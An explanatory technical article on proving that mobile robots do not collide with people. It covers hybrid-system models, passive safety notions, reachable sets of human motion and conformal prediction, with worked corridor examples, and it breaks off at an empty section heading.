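# Safety of robots moving near people: formal guarantees from equations of motion

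## Robots, people and equations of motion

The motion of a computer-controlled robot obeys the laws of mechanics, so engineers can describe it with differential equations. They can then write "the robot never drives into a person" as a condition on every motion those equations allow. A proof of that condition is a formal guarantee, and it covers even untested situations, provided that the equations fit the real machine. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) reports such proofs for ground robots, railway systems and an airborne collision avoidance system.

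The safety of robots near people matters more as robots move out of closed-off production halls. A record 5 million industrial robots were operating in factories in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots that year, 24% more than in 2024, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. These sales figures cover a sample of 238 suppliers, not the whole industry.

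A wheeled robot drives along a corridor at 1 metre per second while a person walks towards it. The robot can accelerate or brake at 1 m/s², gaining or losing 1 metre per second of speed each second. Its computer updates its control decision at least every 0.05 seconds. The person moves at up to 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, and may stop or turn round at any time. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) calculated safe distances for several robot configurations, including this one, which they consider reasonable for driving indoors.

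### State and motion

The state of a system is the set of numbers that describe it at one instant. In the corridor, four numbers are enough: the robot's position p and speed v, and the person's position q and velocity w. A proof about this system can use only these variables, so choosing them means making a claim about what matters for safety.

Two equations describe the robot:

p′ = v

v′ = a

The prime stands for the rate of change over time. Speed is the rate of change of position, and the acceleration a, which the computer sets, is the rate of change of speed. The remaining letters are fixed limits.

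| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A | the robot's greatest acceleration | 1 m/s² |
| b | the braking rate it can rely on | 1 m/s² |
| ε | the longest time between two decisions | 0.05 s |
| V | the person's greatest speed | 1.6 m/s |

The computer can choose any acceleration a between −b and A. While a stays constant, a robot with starting speed v has speed v + at after t seconds and has travelled vt + at²/2. Mitsch and colleagues let the equations apply only while the speed is zero or more, because braking cannot make a robot reverse. Without this limit, a robot moving at 1 m/s with a = −1 m/s² would stop after one second and be reversing at 1 m/s after two.

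It matters that the computer sets the robot's acceleration rather than its speed. The dynamic window algorithm, a well-known obstacle avoidance method from 1997, assumes that a controller can change the speed instantly. Mitsch and colleagues object that a real robot cannot go from a speed of 20 to 2 in an instant. In a model where the robot could stop instantly, driving right up to the person would count as safe.

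The model describes the person's motion much more loosely, as q′ = w, where w can take any value between −1.6 and 1.6 m/s and can jump between values. It doesn't assume anything about where the person wants to go. Platzer calls this kind of open choice nondeterminism. Anything proved about the model therefore holds for every way the person might choose to move within these limits, including unreasonable ones.

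On an open floor the state is larger, because each position takes two coordinates and the robot also has a direction and a rate of turning. The modeller can still represent the robot as a point, but must then enlarge every obstacle by the robot's shape.

### What happens between decisions

In each cycle of its control loop, a robot's computer reads the sensors, chooses an acceleration, and sends the command to the motors or brakes. The robot keeps following that command until the next one takes effect, whatever the person does meanwhile. The limit ε on this interval must account for sensor and motor delays and computing time as well as the sampling rate. The robot may react sooner than ε but never later. Without this limit, no safety proof could succeed, because the controller might never run again.

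Suppose the robot has just begun to accelerate when the person sets off towards it at full speed. In 0.05 seconds the robot covers 1 × 0.05 + ½ × 1 × 0.05², or about 0.051 m, and the person covers 1.6 × 0.05 = 0.08 m. The gap has shrunk by 13 cm before the robot can respond. Under a rule such as "brake when the person is nearer than 1 m", the robot does not brake at a reading of 1.01 m, and by the next reading the gap may be 0.88 m. If the loop took half a second, the gap would shrink by 1.43 m. Braking then takes about another second, during which both keep moving.

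Engineers call this a hybrid system because a computer makes decisions at separate moments while bodies move continuously in between. In each round of the corridor model, the person picks any velocity up to 1.6 m/s, the robot picks an acceleration that its rules permit, and then both move according to their equations for at most 0.05 seconds. The round may repeat any number of times. In a refined version by Mitsch and colleagues, the person can also change velocity as often as they like within the robot's 0.05 seconds, which is closer to how people behave. The computer's decisions and the physical motion affect each other. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) gives the example of a car whose controller changes the acceleration, while the car's movement determines the speed readings that the controller uses for its next decision.

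Checking the software alone can therefore miss a collision. A program may meet its specification by commanding full braking whenever the measured gap falls below 20 cm, but the robot will still hit the person because it cannot stop within 20 cm at 1 m/s. Checking the equations of motion alone is not enough either, because they allow both full braking and full acceleration towards the person, and the program determines which happens.

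Mitsch and colleagues describe gaps in earlier research. One computer-checked proof showed that a C program correctly implements the dynamic window algorithm, but the program's effect on the robot's motion was argued only informally, with pen and paper. An analysis of how unpredictable obstacles could move left out the motion of the robot. The proofs by Mitsch and colleagues treat the decisions and the motion in one model.

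### Constraints and costs

A designer can build "do not hit anyone" into a controller as a constraint or as a cost. A constraint must hold on every motion the model allows, so a motion that breaks it is ruled out, however good it is otherwise. A cost is a single number that an optimiser minimises, and closeness to people adds to that number, along with travel time or energy.

Suppose a robot can either wait for a person to pass and lose 12 seconds, or squeeze through and lose 2. The designer sets a penalty of one point per second of delay and 8 points for passing too close. Squeezing through totals 10 points and waiting totals 12, so the optimiser selects squeezing through. If the penalty for passing too close were 20 points, the optimiser would select waiting, unless waiting took longer than 22 seconds.

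The dynamic window algorithm uses both devices. It first discards every combination of forward speed and turning speed that the robot could not reach within a short time, or from which it could not stop before the nearest obstacle. It then chooses, from the rest, the combination that scores best on progress towards the goal. If none remain, the robot stays on its previous curve, on which the algorithm has already established that it can stop.

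Mitsch and colleagues could leave the optimiser out of their proof because they show that every option it can choose is safe, so safety does not depend on which one scores best. The result also applies to quite different path planners, if something checks their decisions against the same conditions while the robot runs.

Methods that trade safety against other aims are useful, particularly when outcomes are uncertain and a ranking of risks is the best information available. But the ranking covers only the options considered, and all of them may be unsafe. Mitsch and colleagues point out that a planner that generates paths at random and then prefers those with a low probability of collision may not have generated any collision-free path. They also note that a planner in which the user sets the balance between safety and progress does not guarantee safety under all circumstances.

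### Safety and liveness

If avoiding collisions were the only aim, the design would be trivial: never move. If arriving were the only aim, it would be just as trivial: drive at full speed towards the goal and ignore everyone. Mitsch and colleagues use these two controllers to explain why a robot needs two kinds of requirement. A safety property states that something bad, such as a collision, never happens on any allowed motion. A liveness property states that something good, such as reaching the goal, does eventually happen. The motionless robot lacks liveness and the reckless one lacks safety. (Even the motionless robot raises a question, since a person can walk into it, and the definition of safety has to say whether that counts.)

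*Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* gives the example of a car merging onto a highway. The safest course is to wait until no other vehicle is near, but that is impractical on a busy road, so a specification that only rules out collisions is not enough.

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for stating and proving properties of hybrid systems. If α stands for the whole model of robot and person, [α]P means that P is true after all runs of α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P is true after at least one run. Safety claims require the square brackets. The angle brackets express a modest form of liveness, namely that the robot can reach its goal if it makes the right choices. To prove that it will do so by a deadline, Mitsch and colleagues had to restrict those choices. In their model of a robot on a straight lane, the robot is no longer free to brake whenever it chooses. It must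 accelerate fully whenever it can do so without overshooting, and with that rule every run ends inside the goal region in time.

Liveness also requires stronger assumptions about other people. Someone who steps into the robot's way each time it finds a new path can keep it from its goal forever, and no controller can prevent this. For a robot that crosses an intersection, Mitsch and colleagues therefore assume that the other party always keeps up some minimum speed and so never stops in the middle. Their basic proof that the moving robot hits nobody assumes only that the other party moves continuously and has a known top speed. In the corridor, a guarantee that the robot arrives would likewise have to assume that the person gets out of the way at some point.

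### Testing, simulation and proof

Testing runs a real robot in a real corridor, with its actual brakes and floor. Simulation replaces the hardware and physics with a model, which makes many more runs practical but loses some realism. Both cover only the cases that someone ran. A thousand trials may end without contact and still not show what happens when the person starts 10 cm closer, or turns back just after the robot has decided to accelerate. In their survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) judge that testing and simulation alone are not enough to ensure that autonomous robots work correctly.

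Because a proof uses symbols rather than the particular numbers of a test, it can establish a result for every top speed V, every braking rate b and every sequence of choices by robot and person, which covers infinitely many motions. However, the proof covers only the model. If a theorem assumes that the robot brakes at 1 m/s², but on a wet floor it brakes at only 0.5 m/s², the theorem is still true but no longer applies. Testing the robot on that floor could reveal this problem, which the proof cannot detect.

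Stating a claim formally exposes its assumptions. Platzer illustrates this with a bouncing ball that starts at height H. The seemingly obvious claim that the ball will stay between the ground and H is false as a statement about all possible starting values, because it doesn't require the ball to start at rest, and a ball thrown upwards rises above H immediately. Platzer's corrected version adds that the initial velocity is zero and that gravity pulls downwards, and it fixes how much speed the ball keeps at each bounce. An informal requirement for a robot can hide similar gaps. Mitsch and colleagues remark that "It should not collide with obstacles" leaves room for someone to accept a collision when the alternatives look worse.

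No method is best in every respect. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* notes that less exhaustive methods can generally handle more complex systems more realistically, and recommends combining methods, including checks that run while the robot operates.

Three questions remain for the robot in the corridor. What should the safety condition require, given that the person can walk into a stopped robot? What does the condition mean once a designer turns it into a penalty for an optimiser or a learning system? And how much assurance does a theorem about p, v, q and w give about a machine with worn brakes and a dirty sensor?

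## What it can mean that a robot does not hit a person

The obvious way to write "the robot never hits the person" is as a condition on the distance between them. If p is the robot's position and q is the nearest point of the person's body, the condition is

‖p − q‖ > 0

where the double bars stand for distance. No controller can guarantee this on every motion that the corridor model allows. The person may choose any velocity up to 1.6 m/s, so one allowed motion is that they walk up to the parked robot and bump into it. Driving away only delays the contact. A robot that retreats at 1 m/s loses 0.6 m to the person every second, and the corridor ends somewhere.

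Researchers have therefore replaced it with several weaker conditions. These differ in what the robot must do and in what they assume about the person, and a robot can satisfy one while violating another.

### Inevitable collision states

A collision can be certain well before it happens. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable Collision States*, named a state an inevitable collision state if the robot will eventually hit something whatever it does next. *The Region of Inevitable Collision* (LaValle, 2006) gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, 2 metres from a large wall. The corridor robot needs 0.5 m to stop from 1 m/s, so if it is moving at that speed towards the end wall, is 0.3 m away and cannot swerve, it is already in such a state.

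*A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) formally defines a state s as an inevitable collision state if every sequence of commands φ that the robot could follow from s leads to a collision at some time t. A robot that stays out of these states can always follow at least one sequence of commands indefinitely without hitting anything.

The gap a robot needs to avoid a collision depends on how the other object moves. Suppose a robot travels at 1 m/s towards a loose trolley that is rolling towards it at a constant 1.6 m/s. The trolley would hit the robot if it only stopped, so the robot has to brake, reverse and match the trolley's speed. Fraichard shows that this takes a gap of (v + u)²/(2a), where v is the robot's speed, u is the trolley's speed and a is the robot's greatest acceleration. If a is 1 m/s², the gap is 3.38 m, compared with 0.5 m for a fixed obstacle. If the robot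 cannot reverse as fast as the trolley rolls, no gap is large enough in a long straight corridor.

Fraichard derives three requirements from such examples. A robot deciding on a motion must account for its own dynamics and the future movement of other objects, and it must look ahead without a time limit. Fraichard then checks the methods used by several robots that had worked among crowds, including the museum guides Rackham and Minerva and an automated wheelchair called MAid. Every method broke at least one requirement. Two treated moving people as stationary, and a third ignored any collision beyond a fixed time horizon.

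Yet these machines had run for long periods without noticeable collision problems. Fraichard conjectures that people avoided the robots, and that the same robots might have had collisions among blind people. The paper has no data on who gave way to whom. Still, the conjecture is a good reason not to treat a collision-free record in a museum as evidence about the controller alone.

The definition works well when the future is known, but a robot cannot know where a person will go. The cautious response is to allow for every place the person could reach. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) represents these places as a disc that grows at the person's top speed. In a corridor 20 m long, a person who starts at one end and has a top speed of 1.6 m/s could be anywhere after 12.5 seconds. From then on,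 no place is certain to be free, so every state counts as an inevitable collision state and the concept no longer helps the robot choose between states.

Some earlier results guarantee that no collision ever happens, but they rely on assumptions that, as Bouraine and colleagues note, rarely hold in practice. One of these results requires the robot's top speed to be a multiple of everyone else's.

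A different response is to estimate probabilities. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues (2010) found that a robot that avoids all inevitable collision states has to stop and wait too often among many people. They instead estimate the probability of a collision from each state and let the robot proceed when it is acceptably low. Fraichard, whose motto is "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing," objects in an article for *ERCIM News* that this approach can minimise risk but cannot supply a provable guarantee.

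### Four definitions

*Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* (Maček, Vasquez and colleagues, 2009) proposed two such lesser guarantees for a self-driving car: passive safety and passive friendly safety. *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer, 2013) proved both for a version of the dynamic window algorithm. The 2016 article by Mitsch and colleagues added static safety and a new notion, passive orientation safety.

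| Notion | What the robot must do | What it assumes about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | Never touch anyone | Stands still throughout |
| Passive safety | Never touch anyone while it is itself moving | Moves no faster than V |
| Passive friendly safety | The same, and stop only where the person still has room to stop | Also reacts within a known time and can brake at a known rate |
| Passive orientation safety | Never touch, while moving, anyone it could see when it chose its path, and stay within the area it saw | Moves no faster than V, and keeps clear if out of the robot's view |

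**Static safety** is the original condition, ‖p − q‖ > 0, in a world where only the robot moves, so the robot is responsible for every collision. The guarantee is strong and comparatively simple to prove, but it covers shelves and pillars rather than people. A robot that approaches a standing person at 1 m/s and plans to stop just short of them satisfies this condition but will hit them if they step forward at the wrong moment.

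**Passive safety** limits the condition to the time when the robot is moving:

v ≠ 0 → ‖p − q‖ > 0

The arrow means "if … then". Such a statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a robot with speed zero satisfies it automatically.

Maček and colleagues define the same idea for a single state, which is passively safe if the robot has at least one way of braking to a stop without a collision. In all other states, every way of braking leads to a collision before the robot stops. Bouraine and colleagues call these braking inevitable collision states.

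With this change, the robot only has to account for where people could be until it has stopped, instead of looking ahead forever. From 1 m/s, the corridor robot stops in one second, during which the person can move at most 1.6 m. Nothing that happens after that second can make the robot unsafe in the passive sense. A later section works through the proof of how much distance the robot must keep as a result.

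**Passive friendly safety** also gives the person room to stop. Suppose they need a time τ to react and can then slow down at a rate of at least B. At top speed V they cover a distance τV before reacting and V²/2B while braking. For someone who walks at 1.6 m/s, reacts within 0.5 s and slows at 2 m/s², that makes 0.8 m plus 0.64 m, or 1.44 m. In the notation of differential dynamic logic, the additional condition is

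(v = 0 and ‖p − q‖ > V²/2B + τV) → ⟨person⟩(‖p − q‖ > 0 and w = 0)

In words, if the robot stands still with that much room between it and the person, then the person has at least one way of moving that ends at a standstill without contact. The angle brackets, which mean "after at least one run", are suitable here because the person only needs to be able to stop and may choose not to. The model of the person inside the brackets has to include gradual braking, as the robot's model does. If the person could stop instantly, any gap would be enough.

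The formula is also true when the robot has stopped too near the person, because its first half is then false. It therefore does not forbid stopping too near, even when combined with passive safety, as in the overview table by Mitsch and colleagues. Their main text fixes this by also requiring ‖p − q‖ > V²/2B + τV. Read literally, this requirement is too strong, because a person can make it false by walking up to a robot that has been parked for an hour.

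The 2013 version by Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer avoids both difficulties. As long as the robot is moving, its distance from the person must exceed

v²/2b + V²/2B + V(v/b + τ)

As the robot's speed v approaches zero, the expression shrinks to V²/2B + τV. The person therefore has enough room to stop when the robot comes to rest, and what they do with that room afterwards doesn't count against the robot. Maček and colleagues had expressed the same idea in terms of time, requiring the robot's braking manoeuvre to stay free of collisions for the robot's braking time plus the longest braking time of anyone nearby.

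**Passive orientation safety** is meant for robots that cannot see all around. It excuses one kind of contact during motion:

v ≠ 0 → (‖p − q‖ > 0 or (the person was out of view and |β| < γ))

Here γ is the angular width of the robot's field of view, and β is the angle the robot has turned since it chose its current curve. "Out of view" means out of view when the robot chose that curve. When β reaches γ, the robot is leaving the area it could see at that time, and the excuse no longer applies.

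The robot may therefore choose only curves on which it can stop before it reaches the edge of that area. On a curve of radius r, the edge is a distance γr away along the curve, with γ in radians. At 1 m/s the corridor robot needs about 0.6 m to stop, including reaction time. With a 60° field of view, the edge is 1.05 m away along a curve of radius 1 m, which is enough, but only 0.52 m away along a curve of radius 0.5 m, so the robot must not take the tighter curve at that speed.

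### Hard cases

If a robot drives into a doorway and stops, and a second later someone runs round the corner and crashes into it, passive safety still holds because the robot was at rest. Maček and colleagues introduced the friendly version because of cases like this. Their example is a robot that drives onto a railway track because it would have time to stop before a train hit it, even though the train would not have time to stop for the robot.

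Passive friendly safety rules out the doorway stop, but only for people who move as it assumes. A person running at 4 m/s, with the same reaction time and braking rate as before, needs 6 m to stop. If the designer set V to 1.6 m/s for walkers, the robot leaves 1.44 m. The guarantee does not cover this runner, and even the passive part may fail because the runner can reach the robot before it has finished braking. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on how fast the designer assumes people can move, which the next section covers.

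Suppose the robot is driving along the corridor at 1 m/s and someone walks up behind it at 1.6 m/s. If the robot detects them, passive safety requires it to stop before they reach it. Stopping makes matters worse, because it raises the speed at which the person closes in from 0.6 m/s to 1.6 m/s. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer (2014), in *From Safety to Guilty & from Liveness to Niceness*, point out that stopping for someone behind also makes it harder for that person to avoid the robot.

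A robot with no sensor at the back can hardly achieve passive safety. Bouraine and colleagues treat every point on the edge of the visible area as a possible person moving at top speed. This works if the robot can see some distance in every direction, as they assume. A robot with a blind area directly behind it would have to allow for someone already at its back, so it could never start moving.

Passive orientation safety lets this robot drive by making the person behind it responsible for keeping clear. If the person fails to, the robot touches them while moving and still counts as safe. Mitsch and colleagues consider the notion suitable for structured spaces, such as roads with lanes, where others can easily tell where a vehicle is going and what it can see. A hospital corridor has much less structure. In this case, passive safety is therefore impractical as a requirement, and passive orientation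 safety does not protect the person.

The third case is a heavy robot that is standing still and has trapped someone against a wall. If it pushed them there, it violated passive safety during the push. But it may have stopped just short of them and blocked their way out, or they may have slipped and caught a foot under it after it stopped. In either case, v = 0 and passive safety holds for as long as the robot stays there. Bouraine and colleagues remark that under their definition a robot at rest is always passively safe, even if it is in collision.

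The result is the same under passive orientation safety, and also under the 2013 form of passive friendly safety if the foot slipped under the robot after it stopped, although the friendly version does forbid stopping so close to a person in the first place. The basic controller that Mitsch and colleagues verified would even keep the robot where it is, because a stopped robot may set off only if its distance from the nearest obstacle passes a test, and at distance zero the test fails. None of the four definitions requires the robot to release anyone. Such a requirement would need a condition on force or on what happens after contact. Standards for robot arms, which a later section covers, do set limits of that kind.

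### Responsibility and blame

Each of the passive definitions allows some collisions. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer argue that this is unavoidable, because other agents can always make a robot violate a condition such as "never collide" if they try. In their view, people usually call a robot safe if it follows some norm and nobody comes to harm when everyone else follows it too. A robot then behaves correctly if it never causes a collision, even if it is sometimes involved in one. Under passive safety, the simplest such norm, whoever was moving is to blame for a collision.

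A norm of this kind is worth having because it can keep everyone safe if each robot follows it. Bouraine and colleagues prove this for passive safety. A robot that follows the norm can always brake in time to be stopped before any collision, so two such robots cannot collide while either is moving.

Other norms are harder to get right. Under one candidate in Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer, an agent is to blame if it hits something that was within its "domain of responsibility", for instance the area ahead of it, when it began its manoeuvre. If two agents turn sharply, each can hit the other without either having been in the other's domain, so neither is to blame under this rule. Mitsch and colleagues give a similar example of two robots with narrow forward sensors that drive side by side. If their paths cross, each may have relied on the other to keep clear.

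Blame can also depend on what happened earlier. When one car runs into the back of another, the driver behind may have fallen asleep, or the car in front may have cut in too closely. The two situations look the same at the moment of impact. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer conclude that a model probably has to keep a record of such events. The formula for passive orientation safety does this on a small scale by recording whether the person was in view when the robot chose its curve.

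One objection is that finding an injured person at fault does not help them. Robots can be programmed to follow a norm, but people in a corridor have not agreed to one, and some could not follow it. A small child may run without looking, and a blind person may not notice a robot that has stopped silently.

Passive safety withstands this objection better than the language of blame suggests. It assumes only that the person moves no faster than V. They need not see the robot, understand it or cooperate with it, so a blind person who walks at an ordinary pace has the same guarantee as anyone else. Mitsch and colleagues note that a collision with a stopped robot has less impact, so the guarantee also reduces harm in a head-on encounter. In the corridor, stopping the robot lowers the closing speed from 2.6 to 1.6 m/s, which cuts the energy of the impact by about 60% if the robot is much heavier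 than the person.

The objection is stronger against the other two passive notions, which require the person to do something. Passive orientation safety relies on people outside the robot's view to stay out of its way. The extra protection in passive friendly safety assumes that the person reacts within a time τ, so no stopping place leaves enough room for someone who never notices the robot. For people who are slow to react, a designer can choose a larger τ. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.5 s adds 1.6 m to the distance the robot must keep, and in a narrow building it may then spend much of its time waiting.

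## How much of a person's possible movement to allow for

Every guarantee that a robot will not hit someone depends on an assumption about how people move. A weak assumption, such as a top speed, holds for nearly everyone but requires the robot to keep clear of a large area. A stronger assumption shrinks that area but holds for fewer people.

### A limit on speed

Passive safety assumes only that nobody moves faster than V, so after t seconds a person must be in a disc of radius Vt around where the robot last detected them. In the corridor, the radius is 1.6 m after one second and 3.2 m after two. The area grows with the square of the time, from 8 m² to 32 m². Engineers call this region a reachable set, meaning all the places a person or robot could occupy within a given time under stated limits. The designer must also enlarge the disc by the size of a body.

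The robot can compute the disc without measuring the person's velocity. Liu, Roehm and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments*, report that two safety standards, ISO 13855 for protective devices and ISO 13482 for personal care robots, also assume that people always move at full speed. Pereira and Althoff (2015), in *Safety Control of Robots under Computed Torque Control Using Reachable Sets*, take two speed constants, 1.6 and 2.0 m/s, from ISO 13855. The disc's area is 56% larger at 2.0 m/s than at 1.6 m/s.

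Anyone who runs breaks the assumption that people move no faster than 2.0 m/s. Liu and colleagues checked this limit, together with a limit on acceleration, against the recorded paths of 420 pedestrians in a Zurich street. They generated 20,084 test cases, each looking 1.6 seconds ahead, and in 229 of them (1.1%) the person left the predicted region by moving faster than 2.0 m/s.

The region is also larger when the sensor gives less information. A light curtain, for example, detects that someone has crossed a row of light beams but not where along the row. Pereira and Althoff therefore treat everything on the person's side of the curtain as occupied, with an edge that advances towards the robot at 2 m/s. They warn that a region growing this fast may make the robot stop constantly or prevent it from moving at all. In their simulation, a robot arm completed 11 of 16 planned movements when its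 safety system worked in steps of 100 milliseconds and could only let the arm continue or stop it. The arm completed all 16 when the steps were 80 milliseconds and the system could also slow it down. But each step took about half a second to compute, so the method was still too slow for a real arm.

### Limits on acceleration and on body parts

The disc includes motions that no body can make. A person walking away at 1.6 m/s cannot be coming back at 1.6 m/s an instant later. If the robot measures the person's velocity w as well as their position q, and the designer assumes a greatest acceleration c, then after t seconds the person is within a distance

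ct²/2

of the point q + wt. This gives a second disc, which travels along with the person. The person must be inside both discs, so the robot only has to avoid the area where they overlap.

Liu and colleagues set the acceleration limit c to 0.6 m/s². Suppose a person is 1 m ahead of the corridor robot and walking away at 1.6 m/s. Under the speed limit alone, they could turn back and be 0.6 m behind the robot's present position after one second, so the robot must not follow at 1 m/s. With the acceleration limit, they will be between 2.3 and 2.9 m ahead of that position, and the robot can stop in about half a metre. Liu and colleagues also allow for measurement errors of 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s, which widen that range by 0.2 m at each end.

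The safety module checks each command before it reaches the motors. It computes where the robot would go if it followed the command for one time step and then braked fully. If this path stays clear of every person's reachable set until the robot has stopped, the command passes. Otherwise the robot follows the braking path computed for the last command that passed.

In simulation, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s crossed a hall where 60 people were walking. The table gives its average speed in m/s under three models of the person.

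| Model of the person | With the flow | Across the flow | Against the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed in any direction, robot stops if necessary | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Fixed safety zone around the robot, with an outer zone for slowing down | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Limits on speed and acceleration | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The robot never hit anyone while moving under any of the three models. The acceleration limit helped most when the robot moved with the crowd, because people walking ahead of it could not suddenly come back. Against the flow, the robot took 159 seconds to cover 23 m even with the best method. The simulated people also tried to avoid the robot, and people who made less effort to do so might have slowed it further.

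These gains depend heavily on the limit of 0.6 m/s². Someone walking at 1.6 m/s who cannot slow down faster than that needs 2.7 seconds and 2.1 m to stop, whereas real people can stop within a step or two. In the Zurich data, only 12 test cases failed because someone changed direction too quickly, but a robot may startle people in ways an ordinary street does not. Liu and colleagues accept this restriction and recommend the model for closed settings, such as production plants, where people only walk and turn slowly.

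Robots that work within arm's reach also have to allow for hands, which can move while the body stands still. *SaRA* (Schepp, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) represents a person as a set of rounded shapes for the head, torso and limbs. It assumes a top speed of 2 m/s for every part, and a maximum acceleration of 20 m/s² for the torso, 25 m/s² for the head and 50 m/s² for arms and hands. These limits define regions that each part could reach. Limb length defines another kind of region, since a hand cannot be further from the shoulder than the arm is long. Each region contains the entire body part it describes, so a robot movement is safe if it avoids all the regions of any one kind throughout the movement.

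Acceleration limits as high as these help only briefly. For a person standing still, the acceleration disc outgrows the speed disc once ct²/2 exceeds Vt, at t = 2V/c, which is 0.2 seconds for the torso and 0.08 seconds for a hand. The robot arm used by Schepp and colleagues braked in 0.19 seconds on average, so the limit was useful there. It would not help the corridor robot, which needs a full second. With the 0.6 m/s² of Liu and colleagues, the limit would help for 6.7 seconds. Whether the corridor robot may follow someone therefore depends on whether the designer chooses 0.6 m/s², which covers ordinary walking, or 20 m/s², which also covers a lunge.

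### Learned predictions

Most people do not lunge, and their walking paths are fairly predictable. A learned predictor, usually a neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians, uses the last few seconds of someone's path to forecast the next few. The robot can then plan to pass behind a person who is crossing, instead of avoiding everywhere that person could go. However, this approach sets no limit on how wrong the forecast can be.

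Researchers usually rate predictors by average displacement error, the mean distance between the forecast positions and the real ones. This is the wrong measure for safety because an average can hide rare large errors. One predictor might always be 30 cm out, while another is 10 cm out nine times in ten and 2.1 m out the tenth time. Both have an average error of 30 cm, but a margin of 40 cm is enough only for the first.

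The average is also a poor guide to how well a robot gets around. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, had pairs of people build towers of blocks in a space 3.5 m square while a robot drove between the tables. They ran the study in Michigan with a small robot of 24.5 kg and in Toulouse with one of 227 kg, and analysed data from 80 people. Each pair worked alongside five versions of the robot, which differed only in how they predicted people's movements:

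- ignoring people altogether
- assuming that they stand still
- assuming that they keep their present velocity
- a neural network called Human Scene Transformer
- a planner called CoHAN, which assumes that people and robot cooperate to avoid each other

The forecasts reached 4.8 seconds ahead, with average errors from 0.93 to 1.51 m. Assuming constant velocity gave the smallest error at both sites. People and robot together reached fewer goals per second when the error was lower, and the robot that ignored people did better on this measure than either the neural network or CoHAN. People also moved more smoothly when the error was lower, but error was not significantly linked to the workload or discomfort they reported.

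One explanation is that forecasts with the same average error can be wrong in different ways. If a forecast underestimates someone's speed, the robot may start to cross in front of them and block their path. If it overestimates the speed by as much, the robot may only wait. The robots also drove at no more than 0.3 m/s, which gave people plenty of time to walk around them. A robot that ignores people might do much worse at 1 m/s.

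Jafari, Tsai and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot*, also found little benefit from prediction. Their situation was simpler: a robot and a volunteer approached each other along a hall, in 200 trials. Adding a two-second forecast that assumed constant velocity made little difference to distances and times to collision, and no significant difference to the volunteers' ratings. All ten volunteers were young men who already trusted robots.

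### Predictions with a stated coverage rate

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that surrounds a forecast with a region and states how often the region will contain the person. This share is the coverage rate. The method needs a record of how wrong earlier forecasts were. Suppose a robot has made 19 forecasts for one second ahead, with these errors in centimetres, sorted by size:

5, 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 21, 22, 24, 26, 29, 31, 35, 38, 42, 55, 90

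For 90% coverage, the designer takes the 18th smallest of the 19 earlier errors, 55 cm, and draws a disc of that radius around the next forecast. If the new error arises in the same way as the old ones, it is equally likely to have any rank among all 20. It exceeds 55 cm only if it ranks 19th or 20th, so the disc contains the person with probability 18/20. In general, with n earlier errors and a tolerated miss rate δ, the radius is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. For 95% coverage, that is the 19th value, 90 cm. For 99% coverage, it would be the 20th, but there are only 19, so the robot would need at least 99 earlier errors.

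The method works with any predictor, because a poor one gets a larger disc. In the example, the 90% disc has about an eighth of the area that the speed limit of 1.6 m/s would require. But the 90% coverage is an average over all forecasts. If one passer-by in ten is a running child, the discs could contain every adult and miss every child, and the coverage would still be 90%. The corridor robot decides 20 times a second, so at 90% coverage two forecasts a second miss on average. Most of these misses do no harm, because the person may leave the disc on the side away from the robot.

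*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the radius while the robot drives. The radius grows when a forecast misses and shrinks slightly when one succeeds. With a tolerated miss rate of 10% and a step size of 10 cm, for instance, a miss adds 9 cm and a success removes 1 cm, so the radius stays level when one forecast in ten misses. Another term responds to the accumulated surplus of misses and makes the region infinite if the surplus becomes too large, so that the next forecast cannot miss. Each of the 12 future time steps in a forecast has its own radius.

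Large regions can leave a planner with no permitted path. Guo and colleagues deal with this by separating planning from checking. The planner treats closeness to people only as a penalty and always proposes some path. A separate check accepts the path if it stays outside the regions at every step. If the path fails, the robot tries a few standard alternatives, such as holding its position, slowing down or turning while it brakes. If none passes, the robot brakes anyway and the system records that it had no certified action.

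Guo and colleagues prove that the share of time steps in which the robot is too close to someone is at most

δ + r + m + u

Here m is the share of steps in which the robot failed to track someone nearby, u is the share in which it had no certified action, and r is an allowance that shrinks slowly as the robot keeps running. If a certain tuning constant equals 1, r is still about 0.11 after a million steps, which would more than double a tolerated rate of 10%. A smaller constant reduces r but makes the regions infinite sooner. No path passes a check against an infinite region, so u rises.

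In simulation, a robot using CoCoNav had to cross a 10 m by 10 m area with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians, who walked towards it, across its path or in random directions. Over 90 runs, ten for each combination, it reached its goal in 83 and collided in two. An earlier method, which uses adjustable conformal regions as hard constraints, never reached the goal in time when eight people walked towards the robot. It averaged 102 seconds, compared with 39 for CoCoNav.

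Ten runs are too few to measure a collision rate, because even zero collisions would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 26%. In one scene with eight pedestrians, CoCoNav collided in 10% of runs in the main comparison and in 20% in a separate comparison.

### When people react to the robot

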